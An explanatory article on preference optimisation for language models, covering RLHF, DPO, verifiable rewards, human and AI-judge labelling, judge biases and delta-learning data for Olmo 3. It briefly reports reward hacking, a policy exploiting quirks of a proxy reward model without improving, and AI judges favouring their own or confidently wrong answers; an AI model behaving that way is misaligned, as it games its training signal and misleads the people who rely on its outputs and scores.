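# Preference optimisation for language models: methods, bottlenecks and open problems

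## What preference optimisation is and where it sits in training

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons. A person or another AI model picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training makes the model more likely to produce responses like the preferred one. Developers use it late in training to shape qualities that are hard to define with rules, such as helpfulness, tone and harmlessness. It is part of post-training, which turns a model that only continues text into a usable assistant. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) traces the term "post-training" to OpenAI and lists three methods under it: imitation of example responses, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

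### Response probabilities and supervised fine-tuning

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the response so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response is the product of these token probabilities. With $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for a response of $m$ tokens and $\pi$ for the model's distribution:

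$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} \pi(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 make a response with a probability of 0.36. Long responses have tiny probabilities (200 tokens at 0.8 each come to about $4 \times 10^{-20}$), so training programs add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities. Researchers use "policy", a term from reinforcement learning, for the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

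Training starts with pretraining, which fits these probabilities to an enormous body of text. Llama 3, Meta's 2024 model family, was pretrained on more than 15 trillion tokens, according to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026). The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but is poor at selecting which parts to use. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A good model should be able to describe the misconception, but should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

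Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual next step. Experts or a stronger model write good responses to a set of prompts, and training raises the probability of each token in those responses. SFT uses the same loss as pretraining and changes only the data. After SFT, the model answers questions instead of continuing them, and its answers roughly follow the style of the examples.

SFT has two relevant limits. First, someone has to produce a good response for every training prompt, which is slow and sometimes too hard for the people available. Second, the data contain only responses to imitate, so the model gets no direct signal that a particular error or a curt tone makes a response worse.

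### Why developers collect comparisons

Comparisons ease both problems. Telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, as Lambert argues in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and this holds for AI models that supply labels as well as for people. Someone who can't write a decent poem can still say which of two is better. The gap presumably narrows when checking an answer takes nearly as much expertise as producing it, as with a long proof.

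A second reason to use human preferences is that simple automatic metrics may not fully capture what developers want to measure. A reader can usually pick the more considerate of two replies, for instance, even though no formula scores considerateness. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) gives this limitation of metrics as OpenAI's reason for using human preferences, describing the company's goals as complex and subjective.

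The basic unit of data is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Zeng and colleagues illustrate it with a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The chosen response suggests an apology, a reasonable explanation and a new deadline. The rejected one tells the student to say that they were busy and that professors have to deal with it.

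"Chosen" means only "better than the alternative shown". As Lambert points out, both responses in a pair may be correct, or both wrong, and a model can still learn from the comparison. A pair therefore provides very little information about how good either response is in absolute terms.

### From choices to scores

Most methods need a link between choices and numbers. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every response has a hidden score $r(x, y)$ and that the chance of preferring one response depends only on the difference between two scores:

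$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. If one response has a score of 2 and the other a score of 1, the difference is 1 and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a labeller will prefer the first response about 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Scores of 12 and 11 also give 73%, because only the difference matters, so comparisons alone cannot determine the zero point of the scale.

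The formula comes from the study of how people choose between options. Zeng and colleagues derive it by assuming that a person perceives each option's true score plus random noise and picks the option with the higher total. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which is a bell-like curve, this gives exactly the sigmoid. In this model, a labeller who picks the lower-scored response has made a noisy judgement. Such choices should be common when two responses are close in quality and rare when they are far apart.

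Training starts with the labellers' known choices and searches for scores that would have made those choices probable.

### The shared objective

A learned score is reliable only for responses similar to those that labellers compared. A policy trained only to maximise that score will eventually produce text that scores well but reads badly. Developers therefore keep the policy close to a reference model, a frozen model that is usually a copy of the SFT model.

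They measure the distance between the two with the KL divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler):

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the policy and the reference model assign the same probability to every response, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that are unlikely under the reference model. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, and the reference model gives each a probability of 50%. The KL divergence is about 0.19 for a policy that gives them 80% and 20%, and 0.69 for a policy that always gives the same response. Real prompts have far too many possible responses to sum over, so reinforcement learning programs estimate the divergence from responses sampled from the policy.

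The objective that most of this field shares puts the two parts together:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \; - \; \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The objective is to maximise the expected reward minus beta times the KL divergence from the reference model. According to Lambert's textbook, a larger beta keeps the model near its starting point, while a smaller one leaves it more freedom to increase the reward.

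In the two-response case, the best policy depends heavily on beta. Suppose the responses have scores of 2 and 1, and the reference model again gives each a probability of 50%. With the same labeller preferences throughout, the policy that maximises the objective gives the better response a probability of 52% at a beta of 10, 73% at a beta of 1, and more than 99.99% at a beta of 0.1.

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy among responses for which the learned reward is accurate, and it preserves variety, since without it the policy could collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

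Methods for pursuing this objective fall into two families. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a reward model on the comparisons to score responses, then uses reinforcement learning to train the policy to score well. The other family, whose best-known member is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop.

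### Tasks with a checkable answer

Some tasks don't require preferences. A program can compare a model's answer to a maths problem with a known answer, or run tests on code the model writes. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the results of such checks as the reward. The training loop is otherwise much like that of RLHF, with a verification function in place of the reward model.

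Checks are attractive because they are much harder to fool than a reward model, which is only a proxy for human judgement. The lecture notes *RL from Verifiable Rewards* describe how a policy optimised too hard against such a proxy usually exploits quirks in the reward model without producing better responses. The proxy is unnecessary for mathematics, code and formal proofs. However, a check covers only what somebody thought to test, and a program can pass every test and still be unreadable.

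Much of what people ask of a language model cannot be checked in this way. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had labellers sort the prompts that customers sent to OpenAI's early instruction-following models. Open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts, and classification and question answering, the tasks easiest to grade automatically, about 18%. The mix has surely shifted since, especially towards code. But advice, summaries, fiction and the tone of a refusal still require someone's judgement, so they suit preference optimisation.

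The boundary depends on where the signal comes from, and a single request can fall on both sides of it. Lambert's example is a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence must start with the letter g. A program can check the letters, while the quality of the poem is a matter of preference. Developers can also turn checks into preference pairs by labelling a correct solution as chosen and an incorrect one as rejected, then train on those pairs with DPO or a similar method.

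### From InstructGPT to multi-stage training

Researchers first used learning from human comparisons in 2017, to train simulated robots and agents that play Atari games. From 2019, they used it to train language models to continue text in a given style and write better summaries. Accounts of today's practice usually start with InstructGPT, a set of models that Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI built from GPT-3, a pretrained model whose largest version has 175 billion parameters.

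Their procedure had three stages, and about 40 contractors provided the demonstrations and rankings. The first stage was SFT on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. In the second stage, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on the resulting comparisons. Ranking was an efficient way to collect comparisons because one ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. In the third stage, which used no human labels, the policy generated responses to about 31,000 further prompts. A reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO trained the policy to increase the reward model's scores, with a KL penalty for diverging from the SFT model.

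Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version to the full GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times its size. Imitation accounts for part of these gains. Comparing InstructGPT with the 175-billion-parameter model trained only with SFT isolates the effect of the preference stages, and labellers preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time.

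Most of the people judging the models had also supplied training data, which could have biased the result towards InstructGPT. However, a second group of labellers, who had supplied no training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. The trained models did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, but mixing some of the original pretraining text into the reinforcement learning stage removed much of that gap.

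OpenAI made InstructGPT models the default in its developer interface in January 2022. The company reported that the procedure used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, and suggested that it mostly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had.

Few groups outside the large laboratories could easily repeat this, because the reinforcement learning stage keeps several models running at once and samples new responses throughout. DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, replaced the second and third stages with a single classification loss on a fixed set of preference pairs. In their experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters, it matched or outperformed PPO at sentiment control, summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

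DPO spread quickly among developers of open models. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) reports that by 2024 their recipes had settled on SFT, then DPO, then RLVR, while the closed laboratories ran many rounds of RLHF. Tülu 3, a fully documented recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, illustrates how much data each stage used that year. Lambert, who led the project, reports about a million examples for SFT, about a million preference pairs, and only about 10,000 prompts for RLVR.

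The emphasis shifted away from preference tuning in 2025, when the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek made large-scale reinforcement learning on checkable problems (RLVR) central to its R1 model. DeepSeek still used preferences in the last round of training, through reward models for general requests. Lambert writes in the Manning edition of his textbook that models trained heavily with RLVR still use large amounts of RLHF. Preference tuning made up nearly all training after SFT in 2022 but is now one of several stages.

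## Preference labels from people and from AI judges

Mistakes in preference labels carry through to the trained model, so it matters who chooses between the responses, how they choose, and what influences their choice.

### How people compare responses

A rater usually reads instructions about what counts as better, sees a prompt with two responses, and picks one. Many projects also ask how strong the preference is. An early Anthropic interface offered eight levels, with no middle option for a tie. Lambert notes that developers still reduced these answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before training a reward model. Consumer products gather rougher signals, such as a thumbs up or down on a single response.

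*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA built an open dataset of about 40,000 comparisons. Two vendors, Scale AI and Translated, recruited more than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions. Three to five of them independently judged each pair of responses on a six-level scale, or marked the pair as invalid, and gave a short reason. Raters of science questions needed a relevant degree, and raters of code needed experience as software engineers. Raters could search the web but could not use language models.

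After filtering, the raters' agreement was high, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers had kept only the three most similar judgements for each pair and dropped pairs on which even those three differed widely, so agreement among the original answers was presumably lower. The ratings also differed between vendors. Scale AI's raters mostly gave clear verdicts, while the combined ratings from Translated clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors trained people differently, or that Translated's prompts were easier.

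Raters also don't read everything. de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, blurred the text of 1,000 pairs so that 300 raters had to uncover it with a mouse. Raters tended to skip the later parts of responses, so an error near the end of a long answer may not affect the label. They re-read something in 54% of trials, and those who re-read agreed with each other more often. Long reading times were associated with lower agreement, probably because close choices take longer.

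### What human labels cost

Pay for human labellers varies widely. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk earned one cent per comparison for *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025). De Langis and colleagues paid $3 for a tutorial and ten comparisons, or about 30 cents per comparison. Specialists earn far more. Recruiters were offering lawyers $400 an hour in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). On 4 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* listed work in law, medicine and finance at $300 an hour on one platform and $24 an hour on another.

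Those hourly rates cover AI training work of all kinds. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes professionals who write ideal answers and detailed grading criteria. Developers started paying for criteria because chatbots trained on ratings had become good at sounding clever but remained unreliable. Working conditions may also affect quality. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* lists time pressure, unclear evaluation metrics and inadequate training among US data workers' problems.

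Human labels cost developers more than annotators' wages. Lambert says that a small contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000, and that getting the most out of human data can cost millions. In his account, a typical contract delivers weekly batches for about six weeks. The developer and vendor use the early batches to refine the instructions, and the developer discards more labels from these batches than from later ones. The developer needs its training and evaluation code ready from the start, or the data goes stale before anyone can use it. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on labels they never used in a final model.

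Little human preference data becomes public. Lambert calls its collection one of the most opaque parts of RLHF and says that vendors' default contracts often prohibit buyers from releasing the data. He writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets are the largest recent releases. Many new teams use AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead of human labels.

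### Whether the labels are preferences

Agreement between raters doesn't show that each of them had an opinion to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that raters often have none. They draw on survey research from the 1960s onwards, in which people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. They place labels on a spectrum from answers with no opinion behind them to genuine preferences.

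Their first dataset is PRISM, in which people scored chatbot responses out of 100. The researchers found 44 cases in which one person had scored an identical response to an identical prompt at least 15 points apart, and sorted them by hand:

| Type of label | What the rater is doing | Example of one rater's scores | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answering without an opinion | 10, 50 and 100 for the same polite reply to "Hello" | 25 |
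| Constructed preference | Forming a view on the spot from whatever stands out | 87 and 54 for a neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | Misreading the response or the task | 47 and 1 for a response that only repeated the prompt | 4 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | Wavering on a real view | 63 and 85 for agreeing with a political statement | 1 |

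Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests of whether a rater has a real preference, which should produce consistent answers. Raters can judge the same item again later, judge a reworded version, see the responses in the opposite order, or judge several items that involve the same value. The tests don't detect a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" while others take it to mean "supportive", because that rater's answers are consistent. A basic check is cheap; in their worked example, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 project.

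The second dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), contains 100 people's ratings of the harmfulness of 150 prompts, chosen because people were likely to disagree about them. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of prompts that made essentially the same request in different words. A rater's scores for the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 and 0 to two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. More consistent raters also gave harmfulness scores that were 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

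This evidence supports a narrower claim than the one in the paper's title. Both datasets contain scores out of 100, which can drift as a person's use of the scale changes. Choosing between two responses avoids that problem, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs the paper counts in PRISM, only 65 involve identical responses. In the other 71, the responses differed, so a different score may have been correct. The sorting is also partly circular, because the researchers asked whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, which made greetings almost certain to be classed as non-attitudes.

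The published 18.6% figure may be the sum of two results from a simulation in the paper's appendix, which repeatedly draws five raters and takes their majority verdict. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11 prompts. Together these make 28, or 18.7%. The paper doesn't report how many verdicts a random half of the raters would have changed, and that number could be substantial because the prompts were chosen for disagreement.

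The filter measures how much a person's ratings vary among prompts on one theme, relative to that person's ratings in general, and it doesn't use repeated items either. Someone who carefully rates mild and severe privacy requests differently could therefore count as inconsistent.

Repeated comparisons test this more directly. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of responses to their own ChatGPT queries, then judged the same pairs again three days later. They favoured the same response 68% of the time, with 74% agreement when they had first called it much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. If each person has a fixed preference and sometimes picks wrongly, 68% agreement implies that about one label in five is wrong, since $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. With only 75 comparisons, the true agreement rate could easily be ten percentage points higher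 or lower.

Other judgements are more consistent. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar pairs of responses were on a five-point scale, and no repeated rating changed by more than one point. It may be easier to judge similarity consistently than to judge which response is better.

Random mistakes on close pairs are tolerable because the Bradley-Terry model allows for them and more data averages them out. Systematic errors are more worrying because a model trained on the labels can learn them.

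### What raters reward

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, developed a method for finding out what a dataset rewards without guessing in advance. It has four steps:

1. An embedding model turns each response into a list of numbers that represents its content. The method subtracts one response's list from the other's.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes each input with a few learned features, breaks down the difference. It learns 32 features for each dataset and uses about four per pair.
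3. A language model looks at pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis". Another model tests the description on new pairs.
4. A regression estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, holding length constant.

The researchers applied this to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. The features captured about two-thirds of the signal that a trained reward model could extract from the labels. The features correlate with the votes but may not have caused them.

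Raters generally rewarded direct answers and structured formatting. Many other preferences varied or reversed between datasets. Flippant jokes helped a response on Reddit and on LMArena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers, but hurt it in HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic dataset. Developers often mix such datasets, so they may be training on contradictory labels. The labels also depend on which responses are compared, since raters can't express a preference about something that never differs within a pair.

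The largest effect on LMArena came from refusing a request, which lowered a response's win rate by 31 percentage points. Movva and colleagues examined pairs in which this feature was strong and found responses that rightly refused toxic requests, often paired with unsafe answers. Voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe response. In HH-RLHF, by contrast, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered a response's win rate by 14 points.

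Because the method links each feature to particular pairs, the researchers could swap the chosen and rejected labels on up to 1,000 LMArena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest. They then trained a reward model with 3 billion parameters on the edited votes and tested it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. Its accuracy on safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no significant loss elsewhere.

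Guessing would score 25%, so training on the original votes had made the reward model favour unsafe answers. Even after the edit, the model was wrong more than half the time. The experiment didn't train a chat model, so the effect on a finished assistant is unknown. The swap also replaces voters' preferences with the researchers' view of what is safe, which is a value judgement, though probably the right one for a public assistant.

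### Labels from AI judges

A language model can act as the judge in place of a human rater. The developer gives it the user's request, both responses and the criteria, and asks for a verdict such as "A" or "B". Careful developers ask again with the responses in the opposite order, and a program records a preference pair if both verdicts favour the same response. Developers can also use the probabilities that the judge assigns to "A" and "B" as a measure of its confidence, or ask it to score each response separately.

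Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, takes its criteria from a list of written principles. The Manning edition of Lambert's textbook calls it the earliest large-scale use of synthetic data for RLHF. First, a model writes a response, criticises it in light of a principle and revises it. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on the revisions. Next, a model compares pairs of responses according to a principle, and its choices help to train a reward model. People wrote the principles and, in the original version, also supplied the helpfulness labels.

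UltraFeedback, from 2023, used AI labels for a much wider range of requests. It contains about 64,000 prompts with four responses each, and more than a million pieces of feedback from OpenAI's GPT-4, according to OpenTrain's *RLAIF vs RLHF*. Developers make pairs by taking the highest-scoring response as chosen and a random lower-scoring one as rejected. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4's accuracy limits the quality of the labels. On RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, GPT-4 picked the right response 86% of the time, well behind the best reward models trained on human labels.

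### Cost and agreement with people

AI labels cost far less than human labels. An average HelpSteer3 pair, including the conversation before it, has about 6,000 characters, or roughly 1,500 tokens, so judging it in both orders takes about 3,000 tokens. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) lists April 2026 prices for 21 judges, ranging from $0.15 to $5 per million input tokens. At those prices, labelling all 40,000 pairs would cost between about $20 and $600, plus the cost of the instructions and the judge's output. Three human judgements per pair at 30 cents each would cost about $36,000 in pay alone.

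Norman and colleagues also compared the judges' verdicts with experts' choices on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations. When ties were left out, the judges agreed with the experts 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.38 to 0.51. They attribute the gap to this correction, but it can't fully explain it. Even if judges and experts agreed half the time by chance, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.7. The kappa values apparently include ties, so judges and experts probably often disagree about whether there is a winner.

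Newer models have barely improved on this test. GPT-5.4, from March 2026, has a kappa of 0.46, against 0.45 for GPT-4o, from May 2024. On JudgeBench, where the labels reflect objective correctness, kappa rose from 0.31 to 0.61 between the same two models, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.88. Models have improved much more at recognising correct answers than at matching human preferences. However, noise in the human labels may limit the MT-Bench scores, and the study turned off the models' reasoning.

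AI judges do worse when the preferred response depends on the individual user. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a judge given a user's saved memories predicted that user's choice 59.6% of the time, close to the accuracy of always guessing the more common answer. It also favoured memory-based responses far more often than the users did. A simple model trained on other users' choices reached 72.8%.

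Lambert's rule of thumb in the Manning edition is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. The LMArena votes suggest that human labels are more biased than this rule implies. But a developer who uses one AI judge for every label still gives that judge's biases a lot of influence.

### The biases of AI judges

A judge with position bias favours either the first response or the second because of its position. Norman and colleagues showed the judges each pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would pick each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro deviated from an even split by 0.2 percentage points, Gemini 2.5 Flash by 12.5, and the small open model Qwen 3 8B by 19.2. Qwen also gave almost identical verdicts when asked again, so a developer who checked only for repeatability would have rated it highly. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*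 (2026) recommends judging both orders and averaging the results, which doubles the number of judgements.

The evidence on length is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of the 21 judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested favoured longer responses, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured shorter ones. In *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which tested judges that handle images as well as text, padding a response without changing its meaning affected verdicts more than swapping the order of the responses. Differences in method may explain much of this disagreement. Changing only the length isolates its effect better than correlating length with verdicts across ordinary pairs, in which length and quality vary together. Developers can adjust scores statistically for length, but this only partly solves the problem.

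*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) warns that judges also reward a confident tone, even when the content is wrong. Formatting is harder to classify as a bias because people reward it too. On LMArena, headings, lists and bold text raised a response's win rate by 19 points, with length held constant. A developer who wants plain prose should say so in the judge prompt and check that the judge complies.

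Judges may also favour their own responses or those of related models. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* cites a rough range of 10% to 25% for this effect from earlier work. *MM-JudgeBias* found that judges tended to give their own responses higher scores, but in *Judging the Judges*, judges didn't always favour their own family. A strong model may score its own responses higher because they are better, so a fair test needs an independent measure of quality. The usual remedy is to use a judge from a different model family.

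Norman and colleagues advise that, before relying on a judge, developers report kappa alongside raw agreement, swap the positions of the two responses, run the judge at least three times, and test it on both preference and correctness benchmarks. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* also suggests letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks evidence. These checks still depend on good human labels. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a judge's agreement with people means little on questions where the people had no real preference.

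## How pairs of responses are built

Besides collecting labels, developers have to decide which models write the responses. In one of the two main methods, many models answer each prompt and a judge ranks the answers. In the other, a strong model writes every chosen response and a weak model writes every rejected one.

### Many models and a judge

Tülu 3 used the first method, as *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) describes. Tülu 3's developers collected responses to 271,000 prompts from a pool of strong models, including Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, which have 70 and 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored the responses, and the developers paired the best response to each prompt with a lower-scoring one, as in UltraFeedback. GPT-4o's labels cost about $10,000.

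Any model in the pool can write either the preferred or the rejected response, so no single model's habits correlate closely with the label. The drawbacks are the judge's cost and biases, and the need for models stronger than the one being trained.

### A stronger model against a weaker one

Delta learning, a method from Geng and colleagues, builds pairs without a judge. It takes every chosen response from one model and every rejected response from a smaller model in the same family, because larger models are usually better. In their best dataset, the resulting labels agreed with GPT-4o's on 80.5% of pairs.

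Geng and colleagues tested the idea that a model can learn from the difference (the "delta") between two responses, even if it already writes better ones itself. They first used the number of bold section headings, which is easy to count. Llama 3.2 3B initially wrote 5.9 headings per response. Training it to imitate responses with three headings lowered that to 4.4. Training it with DPO to prefer three headings over two raised the number to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the labels lowered the number to 1.1. DPO moved the model in the direction of the difference between the two responses, far beyond either one, which is useful if the preferred response is of higher quality but harmful if the difference is in something else.

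They then applied the method to the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 SFT model, which averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks. Qwen 2.5 3B (average 57.5) generated the chosen responses, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B (45.8) generated the rejected ones. DPO on these pairs raised the Tülu model's average to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for DPO on the original Tülu 3 pairs. With OLMo 2 7B, the new and original pairs gave averages of 55.0 and 54.8, respectively.

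Geng and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a simple classifier. Each model is a vector, and its accuracy depends on its cosine similarity to the correct vector: $\alpha_0$ for the student, $\alpha_c$ for the teacher that supplies the chosen labels and $\alpha_r$ for the one that supplies the rejected labels. Training moves the student along the difference between the two teachers' vectors, and the student improves if

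$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0 \, n$$

where $n$ measures how far the errors in that difference overlap with the student's own errors. Suppose the student has a similarity of 0.8 and the teachers 0.5 and 0.3. The left side is $0.2 \times 0.36 = 0.072$, so two worse teachers can still improve the student if $n$ is below 0.09. With many dimensions, unrelated errors are almost perpendicular and $n$ is close to zero. Language models trained on similar text may share more of their mistakes.

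Pairing a stronger model's response with a weaker model's does not always help. Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models and found that larger quality gaps gave better results, up to a gap of about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale. Pairing the 72B model with the 32B or 14B model made the student worse. They suspect that when both responses are much better than the student's own, training makes good behaviour less likely. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports that pairs from a 7B and a 3B search model lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 1.3 points on MuSiQue, a question-answering benchmark.

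It is also unclear what the student learns from the difference between the chosen and rejected responses. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) describes DPO on maths responses sampled from a single model, covering all four combinations of right and wrong answers for the chosen and rejected responses. Accuracy rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0% in all four, even when the chosen answer was wrong and the rejected one right. These gains are small, but correct answers can't explain all of them.

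### The preference data for Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI used both methods for Olmo 3, its family of open models. One branch consists of reasoning models, which write a long trace of their thinking before they answer. Few open models provided such traces, so the developers couldn't assemble a varied pool for a judge. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), they instead used delta learning on 200,000 prompts, with Qwen3 32B writing the chosen traces and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones.

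They also tested whether the model could simply imitate the chosen traces:

| Model | Average of ten benchmarks | AIME 2025 (maths) | LiveCodeBench (code) | IFEval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen traces | 83.2 | 71.0 | 89.6 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, which wrote the rejected traces | 35.1 | 15.2 | 34.4 | 62.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B after SFT | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
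| The same model after imitating the chosen traces | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| The same model after DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

Training the student to imitate Qwen3 32B's traces lowered every score, although Qwen3 32B was much stronger than the student. The developers suspect that these traces were worse than those the student had already learned from. Training it to prefer the same traces over much worse ones raised its average score by 2.6 points. Most of the gain was in maths and code, and the student became worse at following instructions.

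For the models that answer without a reasoning trace, the developers also made judged pairs. Their first attempt used a newer judge, GPT-4.1, and added newer models to the pool. It averaged 55.4 on nine benchmarks, no better than the 55.5 from their previous dataset, probably because the new models were all so good that their responses hardly differed. Always including weak models in the pool raised the average to 56.3, and always rejecting the lowest-scored response raised it to 57.4. Delta pairs alone gave 57.6, and combining the two kinds gave 60.4.

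The developers conclude that the two kinds of data complement each other. But about 70% of the improvement over delta pairs alone came from BigBench-Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, where the score rose from 49.5 to 66.9. The other eight benchmarks improved by only about one point on average.

The developers had to handle length separately. In a fifth of the delta pairs, the chosen response was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one, and the gap was nearly as large in the judged pairs. For chat data, they kept only pairs whose lengths differed by 100 tokens or less. This lowered maths scores at first, but the resulting model was more concise and ended up stronger after reinforcement learning.

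### How style gives away the label

If one model writes all the chosen responses, any feature that identifies that model, such as length, also identifies the chosen response. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out how strong such a clue is.

Take a feature that a response either has or lacks, such as bullet points. It appears in a share $p_c$ of the chosen model's responses and a share $p_r$ of the rejected model's. Imagine a guesser who sees only this feature. The guesser picks the response that has it, and tosses a coin if both or neither do. Let $a$ be the share of pairs in which only the chosen response has the feature, and $b$ the share in which only the rejected response does. The guesser is right in all of the first group and half of the ties:

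$$a + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - a - b) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(a - b)$$

Pairs in which both responses have the feature add equally to $p_c$ and $p_r$, so $a - b = p_c - p_r$. If the rejected model uses the feature more often, the guesser does better by picking the response without it, so only the size of the difference matters:

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the chosen model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the rejected model in 30%, a rule that picks the response with bullet points, and guesses at random when both or neither have them, predicts the label with accuracy $0.5 + 0.5 \times (0.8 - 0.3) = 0.75$. This holds whatever the quality of the responses, and more data from the same two models doesn't change the accuracy.

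Overall rates can also hide the problem. Suppose one model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses to maths prompts and the other in 30%, but these rates are reversed on an equal number of coding prompts. Both models then use bullet points 55% of the time across the dataset, so the feature seems harmless. Within each subject, it still predicts 75% of the labels, and a language model can learn this pattern because it can easily tell maths from code.

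When a judge chooses between responses from a pool of models, differences between the models in a given feature average out across the chosen and rejected responses, provided that the feature is unrelated to quality and the judge ignores it. Many judges don't ignore such features, so the features help predict which response was chosen in judged pairs too.

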